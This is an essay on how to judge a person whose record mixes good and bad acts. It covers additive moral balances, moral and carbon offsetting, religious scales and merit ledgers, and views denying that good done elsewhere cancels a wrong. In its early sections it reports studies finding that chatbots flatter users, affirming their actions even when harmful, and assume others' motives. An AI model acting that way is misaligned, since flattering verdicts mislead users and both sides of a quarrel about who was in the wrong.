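# Judging a person whose record mixes good and bad acts: offsetting, desert, and whether an AI system's evaluation can be consistent

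## Judging an act, judging a person and judging what a person deserves

A moral evaluation of a person is a judgment about the whole person rather than about one act. It draws on the person's record, which is the sequence of their morally relevant acts up to a given time. Almost every adult's record includes both good and bad acts, and philosophers disagree about how, or whether, the two should combine. Sentencing judges, employers, biographers and friends all face this problem. In the past few years, people have also begun to bring it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, asking whether their own behavior or someone else's was good.

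Only rough figures exist for how often this happens. On 29 November 2026, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document obtained from an employee, according to Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*. According to the document, which OpenAI has not published, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concern conflicts with other people. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) notes that these figures don't show how many separate users are involved. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a lower share for Claude, roughly 6% of a large sample from March and April 2026, with 12% of those conversations about relationships. Anthropic counted only people asking what they should do in their own lives, so its figure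 is little help in estimating how many wanted a verdict on something already done.

Some people do ask AI models for moral verdicts. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 and looked for cases in which users handed their moral judgment over to the model. Typical requests were "am I wrong" and "who is right", and the paper's example of a user treating the model as an arbiter is "tell me if I'm a good person". In 7,883 conversations that their classifier flagged as moderate or severe, the model most often responded by judging somebody's character. It also frequently declared acts right or wrong and said what people deserve, and it sometimes divided the blame by percentage. Such conversations are unusual (severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the whole sample), but Sharma and colleagues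 worry that users seem to accept the verdicts without thinking for themselves. Even if every user were sceptical, a second difficulty would remain, because a label for someone's character, a share of blame and a claim about desert answer different questions.

The difficulty grows with the length of the record. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* that the situations people describe to a model rarely involve a single act; a friend may have lied once and helped many times.

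### Five questions inside one verdict

Mara, an invented person, saves ten strangers over some years, each time at real risk to her own life. She also commits one tax fraud, and then deliberately kills a man, not in self-defence. If each rescue counts +10, the fraud −5 and the killing −100, her total is −5. These numbers are made up to show how a given way of combining acts affects the evaluation of a record. On some views no such numbers exist, because a rescue and a killing can't be placed on a common scale.

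Someone who asks for a moral evaluation of Mara could be asking any of these:

1. Was a particular act of hers wrong?
2. How blameworthy is she for it?
3. What is her character?
4. What does she deserve?
5. How is she likely to act next?

Wrongness is a property of acts, and a wrong act is one that was not permitted. On the ordinary view, we can know that Mara's killing was wrong without knowing about her rescues. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein (2006) distinguished judging an act from judging a person in reply to a reader of the website AskPhilosophers, who had asked whether enough benevolence could atone for a murder. In his example, John kills a woman in a fit of rage, serves his sentence, and then spends the rest of his life working for the endangered species she had cared about, though he had never much cared about wildlife. On Silverstein's account, nothing John does afterwards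 makes the killing less wrong, but his later work should change our judgment of his character, and we may even come to admire the life he went on to lead. The same distinction applies to Mara, but we may not feel the same sympathy for her, because John's good acts came after the killing and were an attempt to answer for it, whereas hers came before and had nothing to do with the man she killed.

Blameworthiness is the degree to which it is fitting to blame a person for an act. It is distinct from wrongness. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a supplier mislabelled the vial has, on many accounts, done something wrong, yet hardly anyone would blame her. Criminal lawyers grade culpability from purpose and knowledge down through recklessness to negligence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) notes that punishment becomes harder to justify with each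 step down. Mara killed on purpose, which puts her at the top of the scale. Placing someone on the scale requires facts about what they knew and intended, which a short account of a quarrel seldom contains. Language models tend to fill in these facts anyway. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) used simulated requests for judgments on small interpersonal conflicts and found that four widely used models consistently went along with the request and drew inferences about other people's feelings and motives.

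Character consists of lasting dispositions, meaning what someone cares about and is ready to do. A single act is evidence of character, but sometimes poor evidence. One of Anthropic's examples separates the act from the person fairly well. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not clingy, although the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

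Moral desert is the treatment it would be good in itself for someone to receive, given the moral quality of their acts or character. Philosophers usually analyse it as a relation between a person, what they deserve, and the basis on which they deserve it. The basis is the main difficulty when a record is mixed. Mara may deserve prison for the killing and gratitude for the rescues, with each claim settled separately, or she may deserve some overall level of well-being based on her whole life.

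How Mara will act next is a question of fact. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates prediction from moral judgment by asking models whether it is right for an observer to report what they have seen, whether people actually do, and whether the model itself would. The prediction question is about people in general, and one person's next act is harder to predict. Even so, ChatGPT gives firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love the user again, which the internal OpenAI document lists among its faults, according to Infobae.

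Judging what a person deserves is different from predicting what they will do, but the two are easy to confuse because dangerous people and guilty people often end up in the same prison. In a thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rapist falls ill and can never offend again. He reports regularly to a prison so that a crew can film him in prison clothes, which deters others, and he spends the rest of his time at leisure on a tropical island. Punishing him would protect nobody. Many people still feel, without predicting any further harm, that there is some reason to want him punished. Retributivists, who hold that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrong, call that reason desert. Critics reply that the feeling may be only resentment.

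Researchers who grade language models' moral verdicts have had to make some of these distinctions. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic grader of replies to "Am I the Asshole?" posts, in which Reddit users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The grader must first decide whether the poster asked about something already done, something contemplated or a feeling. If the poster asks whether it would be wrong to send a certain email, a reply that their disappointment is understandable does not clear them. If they asked about both, and the reply accepts the feeling but condemns the email, the grader records a mixed verdict. These rules are sensible, but they still leave a good deal of overlap between judging the act and judging the person, since the usual verdict on these posts labels the person because of one incident. Zhang and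 colleagues' experiments on mixed records use the even broader question of which of two people is "morally better", which could be answered on the basis of character, desert or a running total of good and bad acts.

### Duties, and what lies beyond them

Mara's rescues are supererogatory, meaning good beyond what duty requires. Had she stayed on the riverbank and called for help, she would have done nothing wrong. Paying tax, by contrast, is a duty, so doing it earns little or no praise, while evading it is wrong. The scoring of Mara's record therefore gives her no credit for the years in which she paid. Giving no credit for fulfilled duties is already a moral choice. A scorer who gave a small credit for each one would give almost everyone a very large positive total by middle age.

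The killing breaks a moral constraint, a limit on what may be done to a person even for a greater good. Retributivists defend such a constraint when they hold that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person, however many crimes this would deter. If there is a constraint against killing, Mara could not have justified the killing on the grounds that it would save two other lives. But the constraint does not by itself settle how to weigh the killing against the rescues when judging her life, so people who agree completely about what she may do can still disagree about how to judge her.

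Offsetting means making up for a bad act with a separate good act, so that the bad act is no longer wrong or no longer counts against the person. Silverstein denies that John's later life removes the wrongness of the killing, so he rejects offsetting in the first sense. But he accepts that John's later life improves the judgment of John, so he allows at least some offsetting in the second sense.

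### What consistency could demand

A combination rule turns the values of single acts into a judgment of the person, for instance by adding or averaging them. Not every evaluator follows such a rule, but any evaluator can be more or less consistent in answering a single question. Somebody who calls the killing wrong and also calls Mara brave is not being inconsistent, because these judgments answer different questions. When the question stays the same, consistency might require four things.

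The same record should get the same verdict, however anyone words it or divides it into acts. If an evaluator gives +10 to each of ten rescues but only +40 to "ten years of rescue work", the change in wording drops Mara's total from −5 to −65, though her acts are the same. Dividing a record is hard because acts have no natural boundaries, so a tax return with a dozen false entries could count as one fraud or twelve. This requirement applies only to descriptions of the same facts, and a chatbot usually has one party's version of them. It also tends to side with that party. Cheng (2026) and her colleagues found that models asked for personal advice affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford (2026) reported that the models often did so even when users described harmful or illegal behaviour. Both parties to a quarrel could therefore come away believing they were right.

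Rankings of people should not be circular. Suppose an evaluator ranks Ana above Ben, Ben above Carla and Carla above Ana. If a committee uses these rankings to choose an award winner by comparing two people at a time, the result will depend on the order of the comparisons. If it starts with Ana and Ben, Ana advances and loses to Carla. If it starts with Ben and Carla, Ben advances and loses to Ana. Rational choice theorists hold preferences in general to the same standard.

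A further good act should never lower a person's standing. If Mara had handed in a lost wallet after her tenth rescue, nobody should have thought less of her for it. Some natural ways of forming an overall impression violate this principle, even though it seems obvious. The principle covers only acts that are actually good, so a gift made to buy a witness's silence is not a counterexample.

Finally, no record should make a later grave wrong acceptable. This is easy to satisfy as a claim about the act, since an evaluator who judges wrongness on its own will call the killing wrong whatever came before it. It is much harder to satisfy as a claim about the person. Mara stood at +95 before the killing and at −5 after it, so one more rescue would have left her with a positive balance despite the killing. The licence problem is the general form of this result, in which a large enough good record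 outweighs any later harm. It takes some work to determine whether a combination rule can avoid this problem and still meet the other demands.

Two of the four demands hold whatever the truth about morality. An evaluator has gone wrong if its verdict shifts with the wording or its rankings go round in a circle. The demands about further good acts and later grave wrongs are moral claims, and a person could reject either without being confused. Some defenders of adding acts up accept that a good enough life can outweigh a killing.

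The main views of mixed records differ over what, if anything, can be combined. The first view is that good and bad acts add up to a single balance, which determines a person's standing. The second is that good done elsewhere cannot cancel a wrong, so Mara is still fully answerable for the killing despite her rescues. The third is that acts are evidence of character, so judging Mara means working out what sort of person would make those ten rescues and then kill a man.

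## The view that good and bad acts add up to one balance

On the simplest view of a mixed record, each act has a value, positive or negative, and a person's standing is the sum of those values. This is the additive rule. For a record of *n* acts with values v₁ to vₙ, the standing is

S = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

By this rule Mara stood at +95 before the killing and at −5 after it.

The rule has considerable appeal. Suppose two shopkeepers each cheat a customer out of the same sum. One has spent twenty years fostering children whom nobody else would take in, and the other has never gone out of his way to help anyone. An evaluator who looks only at wrongs has to rate them the same. That seems unfair to the foster parent, and applied generally it would mean judging nearly everyone by the worst thing they ever did. If every act counts, the foster parent is still judged worse for cheating, but her twenty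 years of fostering count in her favour.

Adding also gives wrongdoers a reason to do better, since each further good act raises their standing. It makes people comparable because their totals are numbers, so an evaluator who adds can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, or lower someone's rating for an extra good deed.

The argument from reform is weakened by the fact that a sum is the same in any order. Silverstein's John killed first and did his good work afterwards. A man who did the same work first and killed at the end of his life would have the same total. A defender could give John's work extra value because he did it to make up for the killing, but then the evaluator would no longer be adding up acts valued independently of each other.

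The total also depends on the value assigned to each act, and religious traditions that weigh deeds disagree widely about who can assign those values.

### Scales and ledgers

The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides describes weighing a person's merits against their sins in his laws of repentance, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Repentance.3.3*. A person whose merits exceed their sins is righteous, one whose sins exceed their merits is wicked, and one with equal amounts is intermediate. In the more literal translation in Sefaria's *Relationship Between God and Israel (Part 4)*, the weighing depends on the magnitude of the acts, not their number, so one merit can outweigh many sins and one sin many merits. Maimonides gives no table of values because he holds that only God knows how to weigh the acts against each other. He advises people to always think of themselves, and of the whole world,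 as evenly balanced, so that their next act will tip both.

Several of Maimonides's rules depend on something other than the sum of a person's acts. Someone who regrets their good deeds and wishes they had never done them loses the merit of every one. People whose sins outweigh their merits still have a share in the world to come after God has judged them, but murderers who die without repenting have none. Repentance would restore Mara's share, but Maimonides names no number of rescues that would do the same. Other rabbis imagined God interfering with the scale out of mercy. The Posen Library's *Weighing Good Deeds and Sins* includes a saying of Rabbi Yosi bar Hanina in which God takes away one document of a person's transgressions so that the merits will outweigh what is left.

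The Qur'an also describes deeds being weighed on scales. In the translation in Alim's *Surah 7. Al-A'raf*, those whose scale of good deeds is heavy on the day of judgment will succeed, and those whose scale is light will lose themselves. The verses don't specify what happens to the lighter side when someone has done both good and evil. The Mu'tazilites, an early school of Islamic theology that relied heavily on reason, disagreed about this, including two of their leading figures, Abu Ali and his son Abu Hashim. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *JOBBĀʾI*, Abu Ali held that the larger amount of reward or punishment cancels the smaller, while Abu Hashim held that the smaller is subtracted from the larger. With Mara's numbers, the father's rule cancels her rescues and leaves her at −105, while the son's rule is the additive one and leaves her at −5.

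The Shi'i theologian al-Hilli, in *Allamah al-Hilli on Reward, Punishment and Intercession in his Kashf Al-Murad*, rejected both rules. (He reports the father's rule differently, as the latest acts cancelling the earlier ones.) His best argument is that if equal good and bad deeds cancel, a person who has done both is in the same position as someone who has done neither, which he thinks no rational person would accept. He also cites the Qur'anic verse "Whoever does an atom weight of good will see it", which is hard to reconcile with good deeds being cancelled. Another of his arguments is less convincing. If someone has earned five parts of reward and ten of punishment, he says, there is no reason for any particular five of the ten to cancel the reward. But a debtor who owes ten dollars can pay back five without saying which five he has paid.

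Al-Hilli's argument about equal deeds has some force in Mara's case. Her rescues (+100) and her killing (−100) cancel out, so her total of −5 is the same as that of someone who once cheated on a tax return and otherwise did nothing notable. A defender of adding can reply that a total isn't meant to describe a life, just as a bank balance isn't meant to list the payments behind it. That reply is fair if the question is only who ranks higher, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what sort of person Mara is or whether she deserves prison.

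In China, people kept their own accounts using ledgers of merit and demerit, books that listed good and bad deeds with points for each. *The Ledgers of Merit and Demerit* (Brokaw, 1991) describes how these books became widely popular in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The oldest surviving example dates from 1171, according to the FYSK Daoist Culture Centre's *Ledger of Merits and Demerits*. Users examined their conduct every evening and entered positive and negative marks. They totalled the marks each month, balanced merits against demerits at the end of the year, and carried the remainder forward. They recorded only the marks, not the deeds, so a user would eventually have had a balance but no record of how it came about. In an older Daoist text, becoming an earthly immortal required 300 merits, and becoming a heavenly one required 1,200.

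Reed College's *The Records of Life and Death* gives some sample values from the Ming period. Urging someone to go to court might earn five demerits, and bearing slander without complaint might earn three merits. Bearing two slanders would therefore outweigh urging one lawsuit, with one merit left over. White's *lord wenchangs ledger of merit*, on a personal blog that is a weak authority for exact figures, gives odder values. It says that publishing a good medical prescription earned 100 points, setting fire to a house lost 100, and a pornographic book lost 3,000 for each chapter. Few modern readers would accept those values, but an evaluator who rejects them needs others, and adding up points doesn't help in choosing them.

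### What a good deed might offset

Most people who add up their deeds today do it because they want to do something they think is bad and make up for it. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) uses the example of Jeff, who used to avoid meat because of the harm to animals. Jeff calculates that giving an extra $200 to animal welfare charities would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat causes. He would much rather eat meat and give the money than do neither, so he does both. Foerster assumes for the sake of the example that eating meat harms animals and is wrong if nothing offsets it. Readers who doubt this can substitute another harm.

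Jeff might hope for either of two kinds of offsetting. In *wrongness offsetting*, doing the bad act alone is wrong, but doing both the bad act and the good one is permissible. In *blameworthiness offsetting*, doing the bad act alone would make you a morally worse person than doing neither act, but doing both would not. The second name is slightly misleading, because the definition concerns how good a person is overall, not how much blame is fitting for one act. This version matters most for judging a record. If Jeff's donation offsets only his blameworthiness, he still acts wrongly at every meal, but at the end of the year he is no worse a person than if he had done neither.

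As they stand, the definitions cover too much, so Foerster adds three conditions:

- **Harm.** The bad act must still do harm when the good act accompanies it. Dropping a child at soccer practice and never returning would be wrong, and dropping her off and collecting her later is fine, but collecting her doesn't make up for a harm. It means there was none.
- **Avoidability.** It must be possible to do the good act without the bad one. If the only way to reach five people in danger is to step on a bystander's foot, the rescue justifies stepping on the foot. Jeff has no such excuse, since he could send the $200 and eat beans.
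- **Motivation.** The person must do the good act for the sake of offsetting the bad one.

By the last condition, Mara isn't offsetting anything, since her rescues had nothing to do with the killing. The additive rule still counts them, because the sum doesn't depend on why she acted. Offsetting is therefore narrower than adding. Foerster thinks it fairly uncontroversial that some good act and some bad act, done for unrelated reasons, could leave a person as good as if they had done neither. Doing the good act in order to get that result is harder to defend.

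Someone who believes in offsetting can still limit which good acts offset which bad ones. Foerster sets out several possible restrictions without endorsing them. The good act might have to resemble the bad one, so that Jeff could make up for his meat with a gift to an animal charity but not to a malaria charity. Its consequences might have to be at least as good as those of refraining from the bad act, which seems to be Jeff's own test. Or the moral reason for doing it might have to be as strong as the reason against the bad act, or even two or three times as strong. Since many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, this would require Jeff to give more than $200. Mara's scores already follow a rule of this kind, because one killing subtracts as many points as ten rescues add. Finally, the good act might have to be supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond what morality requires.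 Jeff could not then offset anything by refraining from murder, even though he has a very strong moral reason to refrain.

### Whether the donation makes the meat permissible

In *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), the philosopher Amanda Askell uses the names GOOD, OFFSET, BAD and BEST for the options in cases like Jeff's. If a year of eating meat does 10 units of harm and $200 prevents 10, the options compare as follows.

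| Option | Eats meat | Gives the extra $200 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | no | no | 0 |
| OFFSET | yes | yes | 0 |
| BAD | yes | no | −10 |
| BEST | no | yes | +10 |

Maximizing consequentialists hold that we must bring about the best results we can, but they disagree about what to compare. *Possibilists* hold that an act is permissible only if it belongs to the best set of acts open to the person. Jeff could choose BEST, which doesn't include eating meat, so on this view eating meat is wrong whether or not he donates. *Actualists* compare what would actually happen if the person did the act with what would happen if they didn't. If Jeff eats meat, he will donate, which gives OFFSET. If he gave up meat, he would keep his $200, which gives GOOD. OFFSET is no worse than GOOD, so on this view eating meat is permissible.

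Actualism therefore allows wrongness offsetting, but it has the strange implication that Jeff may eat meat only because he is unwilling to give without a reward. If he were more generous and would give the $200 either way, giving up meat would bring about BEST, so eating it would be wrong. Foerster notes that philosophers sometimes reject actualism because of results like this.

Satisficing consequentialists require only that people do enough good, a requirement that can apply to a whole life (the *global* version) or to each act (the *local* version). Suppose a life must produce at least 1,000 units of good, and Jeff's would produce 1,005 without the meat or the donation. Eating meat alone would reduce the total to 995 and would be wrong on the global version. Eating meat and donating would bring it back to 1,005, and every act in the set would then be permissible. On the local version,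 each act has to do enough good by itself, so if eating meat falls short, donating afterwards doesn't make it permissible. Foerster drew this distinction himself and knows of no explicit statement of the global version in the literature, though he thinks some philosophers adopt it without noticing. In its favour, the global version resembles the way people talk about having "done their bit". But if Jeff's life produced 5,000 units, he could eat meat without offsetting it, and the theory sets no limit on what a sufficiently good life would make permissible.

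The results are less definite for rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would do the most good. If rules are judged by what would happen if people *complied* with them, a rule requiring both the donation and the vegetarian diet would probably do more good than one that lets people choose OFFSET. If they are judged by what would happen if people *accepted* them, a less demanding code that allows offsetting might do better, because more people would keep to it. Foerster leaves this open. Commonsense morality is also undemanding enough for most people to follow, and it arguably does not allow offsetting.

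Kantians ask whether an act treats each person as an end and never merely as a means. A favour to one person can't change whether a different act treats someone else merely as a means, so Foerster concludes that Kantian ethics arguably rules out wrongness offsetting. The duty to help others is a near exception. Kant thought this duty was imperfect, meaning that we must help sometimes but not every time. If I have to help either Gail or Ben, failing to help Ben is wrong by itself but permissible if I help Gail. Whether this counts as offsetting depends on whether failing to help Ben harms him. Even if it does, the exception covers only failures to help and not Mara's killing, because the duty not to harm people intentionally is perfect, meaning that it holds on every occasion.

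### Whether the donation makes Jeff no worse a person

If a good act could make a bad one permissible, the two together would leave the person no worse, so wrongness offsetting implies blameworthiness offsetting. Foerster's more interesting question is whether blameworthiness can be offset even if wrongness cannot.

A simple argument for offsetting uses the additive rule. Bad acts make a person worse and good acts make a person better, so some good act should be large enough to make up for a given bad one. Foerster objects that this argument overlooks motive. On the philosopher Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, an act is praiseworthy to the degree that the person's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that justify it. The $200 donation is justified because it helps animals. If Jeff gives only to keep his own moral score level, his reason doesn't overlap with the justifying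 reason at all, so he earns no praise that could offset the meat.

Foerster nevertheless thinks blameworthiness offsetting is possible, because few people are quite like that. Jeff may want to avoid leaving the world worse than he found it, and it is hard to see why he would want this unless he cared about the animals in it. Even if his main concern is his own score, he may care about them a little. He then earns part of the praise for a good deed, and if the deed is large enough, that part could offset his blame. Suppose he gives a kidney to a stranger, mostly to offset eating meat but partly to help. Foerster suggests that five per cent of the praise due for donating a kidney is still a lot, and presumably enough to outweigh the blame for a year of eating meat.

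That last step assumes that praise for donating a kidney and blame for eating meat for a year belong on one scale, which anyone who rejects the additive rule would deny. Foerster's argument shows that bad motives don't defeat the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. It does improve the rule, since an evaluator who adds can discount each good act according to the person's motives. If Mara made her rescues half out of concern for the people and half for the publicity, and each is therefore worth +5, her total falls from −5 to −55. An evaluator who knows only what she did can't make this adjustment.

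### Why not do both?

The most natural objection to offsetting is that Jeff could give the money and also skip the meat. A believer in adding can accept every premise of this objection, because BEST has the highest total in the table. Readers raised it at once when the blogger Scott Alexander defended offsets in Slate Star Codex's *Ethics Offsets* (2015). Alexander couldn't imagine anyone forbidding a flight to a traveller who pays to clean up twice the carbon it emits. A reader, Ben A, replied that anyone with a strong duty to reduce carbon should buy the offset *and* cancel the flight. Only the traveller's own refusal to do one without the other connects the offset to the flight, so he is "negotiating with himself". Another reader compared the arrangement to taking hostages.

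Alexander answered that Ben A's principle sets no limit on giving. However much the traveller has given, he could give more, until all his income went on carbon offsets. Alexander thought it better to set aside a high but limited share of one's resources for improving the world and to spend the rest freely, including on offsets. Askell makes a similar point about maximizing views. If only BEST is permissible, then GOOD is forbidden too, and a vegetarian who keeps every promise but could give more to charity is also doing wrong.

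This reply works against someone who thinks we must always do the most good, but not against someone who thinks we have a duty not to harm and no duty to give the extra $200. For that person, GOOD is permissible because the vegetarian harms nobody, but OFFSET may still be wrong because Jeff does harm, even though the totals are equal.

Askell's other reply is actualist. An offset is by definition something the person wouldn't otherwise do, so a world in which they do it anyway is irrelevant. She compares this with a night when you ought to grade papers but could go to the movies with friends, knowing you would fall asleep when you got home. It would be best to go and then grade the papers, but since you won't, you should stay in. Most people will agree that you should. But there, taking your own weakness into account means missing an evening out, whereas in Jeff's case it lets him eat steak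 for a year. One can accept that people should plan around their failings without accepting that those failings make otherwise wrong acts permissible.

Foerster describes moral triaging, a way of planning around them that doesn't involve permission. Someone who notices seventeen duties they are neglecting, and knows they will give up before meeting them all, starts with those that achieve the most for the least effort. Jeff could put the donation above the vegetarian diet and never get as far as the diet. He would eat meat and give $200, as before, but he wouldn't believe that the donation made eating meat all right.

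The "do both" objection is much weaker against judging people by their totals. The additive rule puts the Jeff who does both at +10, the Jeff who offsets at 0 and the Jeff who only eats meat at −10, and most people would rank them in the same order. The objection counts against inferring that an act is permissible because the total balances, but an evaluator can add up a record without making that inference.

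### Paying for a murder

If only totals matter, the good act doesn't have to resemble the harm it offsets. In Askell's example, eating a steak does 10 units of expected harm, and giving $50 to an animal charity does 50 units of good. If giving $30 to a charity for humans would also do 50 units of good, she can see no reason on a harm-based view to prefer the animal charity. But the same reasoning seems to extend to theft and torture, if the donation is large enough.

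Alexander's post imagines a millionaire who murders a man he dislikes and offsets it by donating to global health. On Alexander's figures, about $3,340 saves a life, and he multiplies this by a hundred to be very safe, so the millionaire gives $334,000. The murder will look like a heart attack, and the victim has no family or friends. If the police waste time on the case, the millionaire can also donate to the police, and if saving one life isn't enough, he can save ten. Alexander still worries that the killer would be crossing a line that less careful people might then cross too, but he suspects that even this could be offset.

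Askell offers the harm-based ethicist three replies. The graver the act, the less likely it is that committing and offsetting it is the best option the person would really take. A society in which people accepted such payments would be terrible. And becoming someone who offsets serious harms will probably make your effect on the world worse. She concludes from these replies that, as things are, we may offset trivial wrongs at most. But it troubles her that all three depend on how the world happens to be, so the theory still implies that a grave wrong with an offset could in principle be better than no wrong at all. *Moral Offsetting*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, favours automatic donations set 5% or 10% above the harm done, but suggests excluding acts such as assault because people wouldn't want to give themselves any kind of permission for them.

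Alexander returned to the problem in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), and argued that whether we can offset a harm depends on its kind rather than its size. He can't imagine anyone minding if somebody builds a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year but also prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less damage, yet he would be uncomfortable offsetting it with a donation to prevent other people from spitting, even if the donation worked. He thinks we can offset the power plant because it only makes the world worse, which we can make up for by making it better, but we can't offset spitting because it breaks a rule that people in a community rely on each other to keep.

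Alexander admits that this is "hand-wavy", and he makes an exception for enormous benefits, such as a murder that cured all cancer forever. He thinks that eating meat breaks no moral rule of this kind, so on his account Jeff has only a harm to offset, not a wrong. The same is true of the traveller and the owner of the power plant. Mara's killing does break such a rule, and Alexander would not let ten rescues offset it.

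## The view that good done elsewhere cannot cancel a wrong

On the second main view of mixed records, good done for other people does not weaken a victim's complaint. The man Mara killed had a claim on her that she not kill him. Saving ten strangers did nothing for him, so his complaint against her is as strong as if she had never rescued anyone. On this view, his brother could accept that she saved ten lives and still be right to think it had nothing to do with the killing.

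This view rests on what philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. A patient can reasonably accept a painful operation for the sake of better health, because the same person suffers and recovers. When one person suffers and another gains, the person who suffers does not get the benefit. Adding up Mara's acts treats eleven people as if they were one patient with ten good years and one bad one.

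Stefánsson argues in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* that if you break Abel's window, you owe it to Abel to mend it. Mending Beatrice's bike doesn't meet that obligation, and neither does mending Abel's car, unless he asks for that instead. Likewise, we owe it to particular people not to harm them. Stefánsson therefore denies that someone who usually behaves well, or even better than duty requires, may occasionally harm others for her own pleasure.

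Another argument for the view starts from the act instead of the victim. Silverstein holds that an act's moral worth depends only on the act itself and the reasons for it. Mara's rescues add nothing to what we know about why she killed.

You can accept this without thinking that moral constraints are absolute. Many people would let someone punch an innocent person if that were the only way to save a thousand others, an example from *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021). The punch is permissible because saving the thousand requires it. Mara's rescues didn't require the killing, so they can't justify it, however many there were. Benefiting the victim isn't enough either. In another of Deigan's examples, a doctor may not amputate your leg for her own modest benefit, even if she goes on to save your life by an unrelated procedure. Likewise, if one of the ten people Mara rescued had been the man she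 later killed, he would have owed his extra years of life to her, but she would have had no right to end them.

### Four responses to a dropped brick

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine that Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot, and they distinguish four things he might do about it.

| What Hiroki does | Kind of response | What Gemma gets |
|---|---|---|
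| Catches the brick before it lands | Preventing the harm | An unhurt foot |
| Lets it break a bone, then pays her hospital bills and helps around the house | Compensating the victim | Something in return for her injury |
| Lets it break a bone, then gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Averting similar harm to others | Nothing |
| Lets it break a bone, then gives to UNICEF | Doing unrelated good | Nothing |

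John and colleagues count a response as an offset only if it does at least as much good as the act did harm, and only if Hiroki means it to make dropping the brick permissible. On standard non-consequentialist theories, they argue, only catching the brick can achieve that. If he was certain he would catch it and does, Gemma has no injury to complain of. If he pays her bills, he has still hurt her and wronged her. (Foerster wouldn't call the catch an offset at all, because it leaves no harm to make up for.)

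Mara's rescues are most like the gift to the bricklayers' charity, except that they came first and she had other reasons for them. Those differences don't help her. John and colleagues think that if a good deed doesn't make an act permissible even when the person does it for that purpose, it surely doesn't when the person has no such purpose.

Many people will feel that giving to the bricklayers' charity is at least better than giving to UNICEF. The offsets people buy, or joke about, tend to resemble the harm. Polluters clean up a different ecosystem, and a parody website once recommended making up for infidelity by paying someone else to stay faithful. Yet the resemblance alone doesn't seem to give Hiroki a stronger reason to protect other people's feet. John and colleagues suggest that people who have caused a kind of harm ought to show that they oppose it. A gift to bricklayers does this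 better than a gift to UNICEF, which makes it a more fitting gesture, but it still does nothing for Gemma.

Sometimes, though, a separate act does seem to make a harmful one permissible. In a case of Deigan's, a villain's machine is about to give an innocent person a painful zap, and the pain depends on the weight on a scale, currently seven pounds. A bystander adds his red one-pound weight and removes a blue one, because he prefers blue. The zap will hurt as much as before, so the victim has no new complaint. But this isn't like catching the brick, because the red weight stays on the scale and adds to the pain. Deigan concludes that the constraint on harming should forbid increasing a harm only when the person doesn't also decrease that same harm by an equal amount. Nothing else Mara did reduced the harm to the man she killed, so she violates even this more lenient constraint.

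### The arsonist and the holidaymaker

If an offset works only by preventing the harm, it is puzzling that so many people accept carbon offsets. John and colleagues illustrate the puzzle with two cases. In *Carbon Offset*, Nikita flies from London to Thailand on holiday and pays an organisation to plant enough trees to capture at least as much greenhouse gas as her flight releases. John and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand such trips would cause one extra death this century, most likely among the world's poor. In *Arsonist's Indulgence*, Marvin, who loves setting fires, burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then pays for better fire safety in new buildings in poor countries, which prevents at least as many similar deaths.

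Marvin clearly acts wrongly. But like Nikita, he does something harmful because he enjoys it and then pays to prevent about as much harm of a similar kind. Anyone who excuses her and condemns him needs to find a difference between them besides the size of the harm.

The usual answer is that Nikita harms nobody. John Broome wrote in 2012 that if you successfully offset all your emissions, "you do no harm by emissions", and William MacAskill wrote in 2015 that offsetting prevents your emissions from ever harming anyone. If they were right, Nikita would be like Hiroki when he catches the brick, and Marvin would be like Hiroki when he gives to the bricklayers.

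The difficulty is that weather is chaotic. Broome himself pointed out in *Against Denialism* (2019) that a small change in one place can lead to very different weather all over the world a few weeks later. If a plane releases gas in one place in May and new trees absorb the same amount somewhere else in June, each will set off its own sequence of storms and droughts, so the trees don't undo what the plane did.

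*Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) illustrates the problem with three imaginary people. If you stay at home, a tornado hits Sumaiya in 2057. If you fly without an offset, one tornado hits Jessica in 2027 and another hits Alex in 2087. If you fly and buy an offset, only Jessica's tornado happens. That is one tornado, the same as if you had stayed at home, but Jessica suffers it because you flew. Your offset helped Alex, but you owed it to Jessica not to harm her, so Stefánsson denies that offsetting satisfies a duty not to harm. According to Elson, Broome no longer holds his earlier view that it does.

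### Counting risks instead of harms

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, who first defended some carbon offsets on the basis of risk in 2022, accept that offsetters probably change who gets hurt, but deny that this is the same as putting anyone at risk. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they imagine that someone is about to draw a ball from a bag to decide who will suffer a harm, and you shake the bag just before the draw. If there are a hundred balls, there is a 99% chance that you have changed who suffers, but everyone's risk is still one in a hundred. They think that emitting greenhouse gas and removing enough of it at the right times is like shaking the bag. The relevant probabilities are those supported by the evidence a person ought to have, because we use the same probabilities when we judge somebody reckless.

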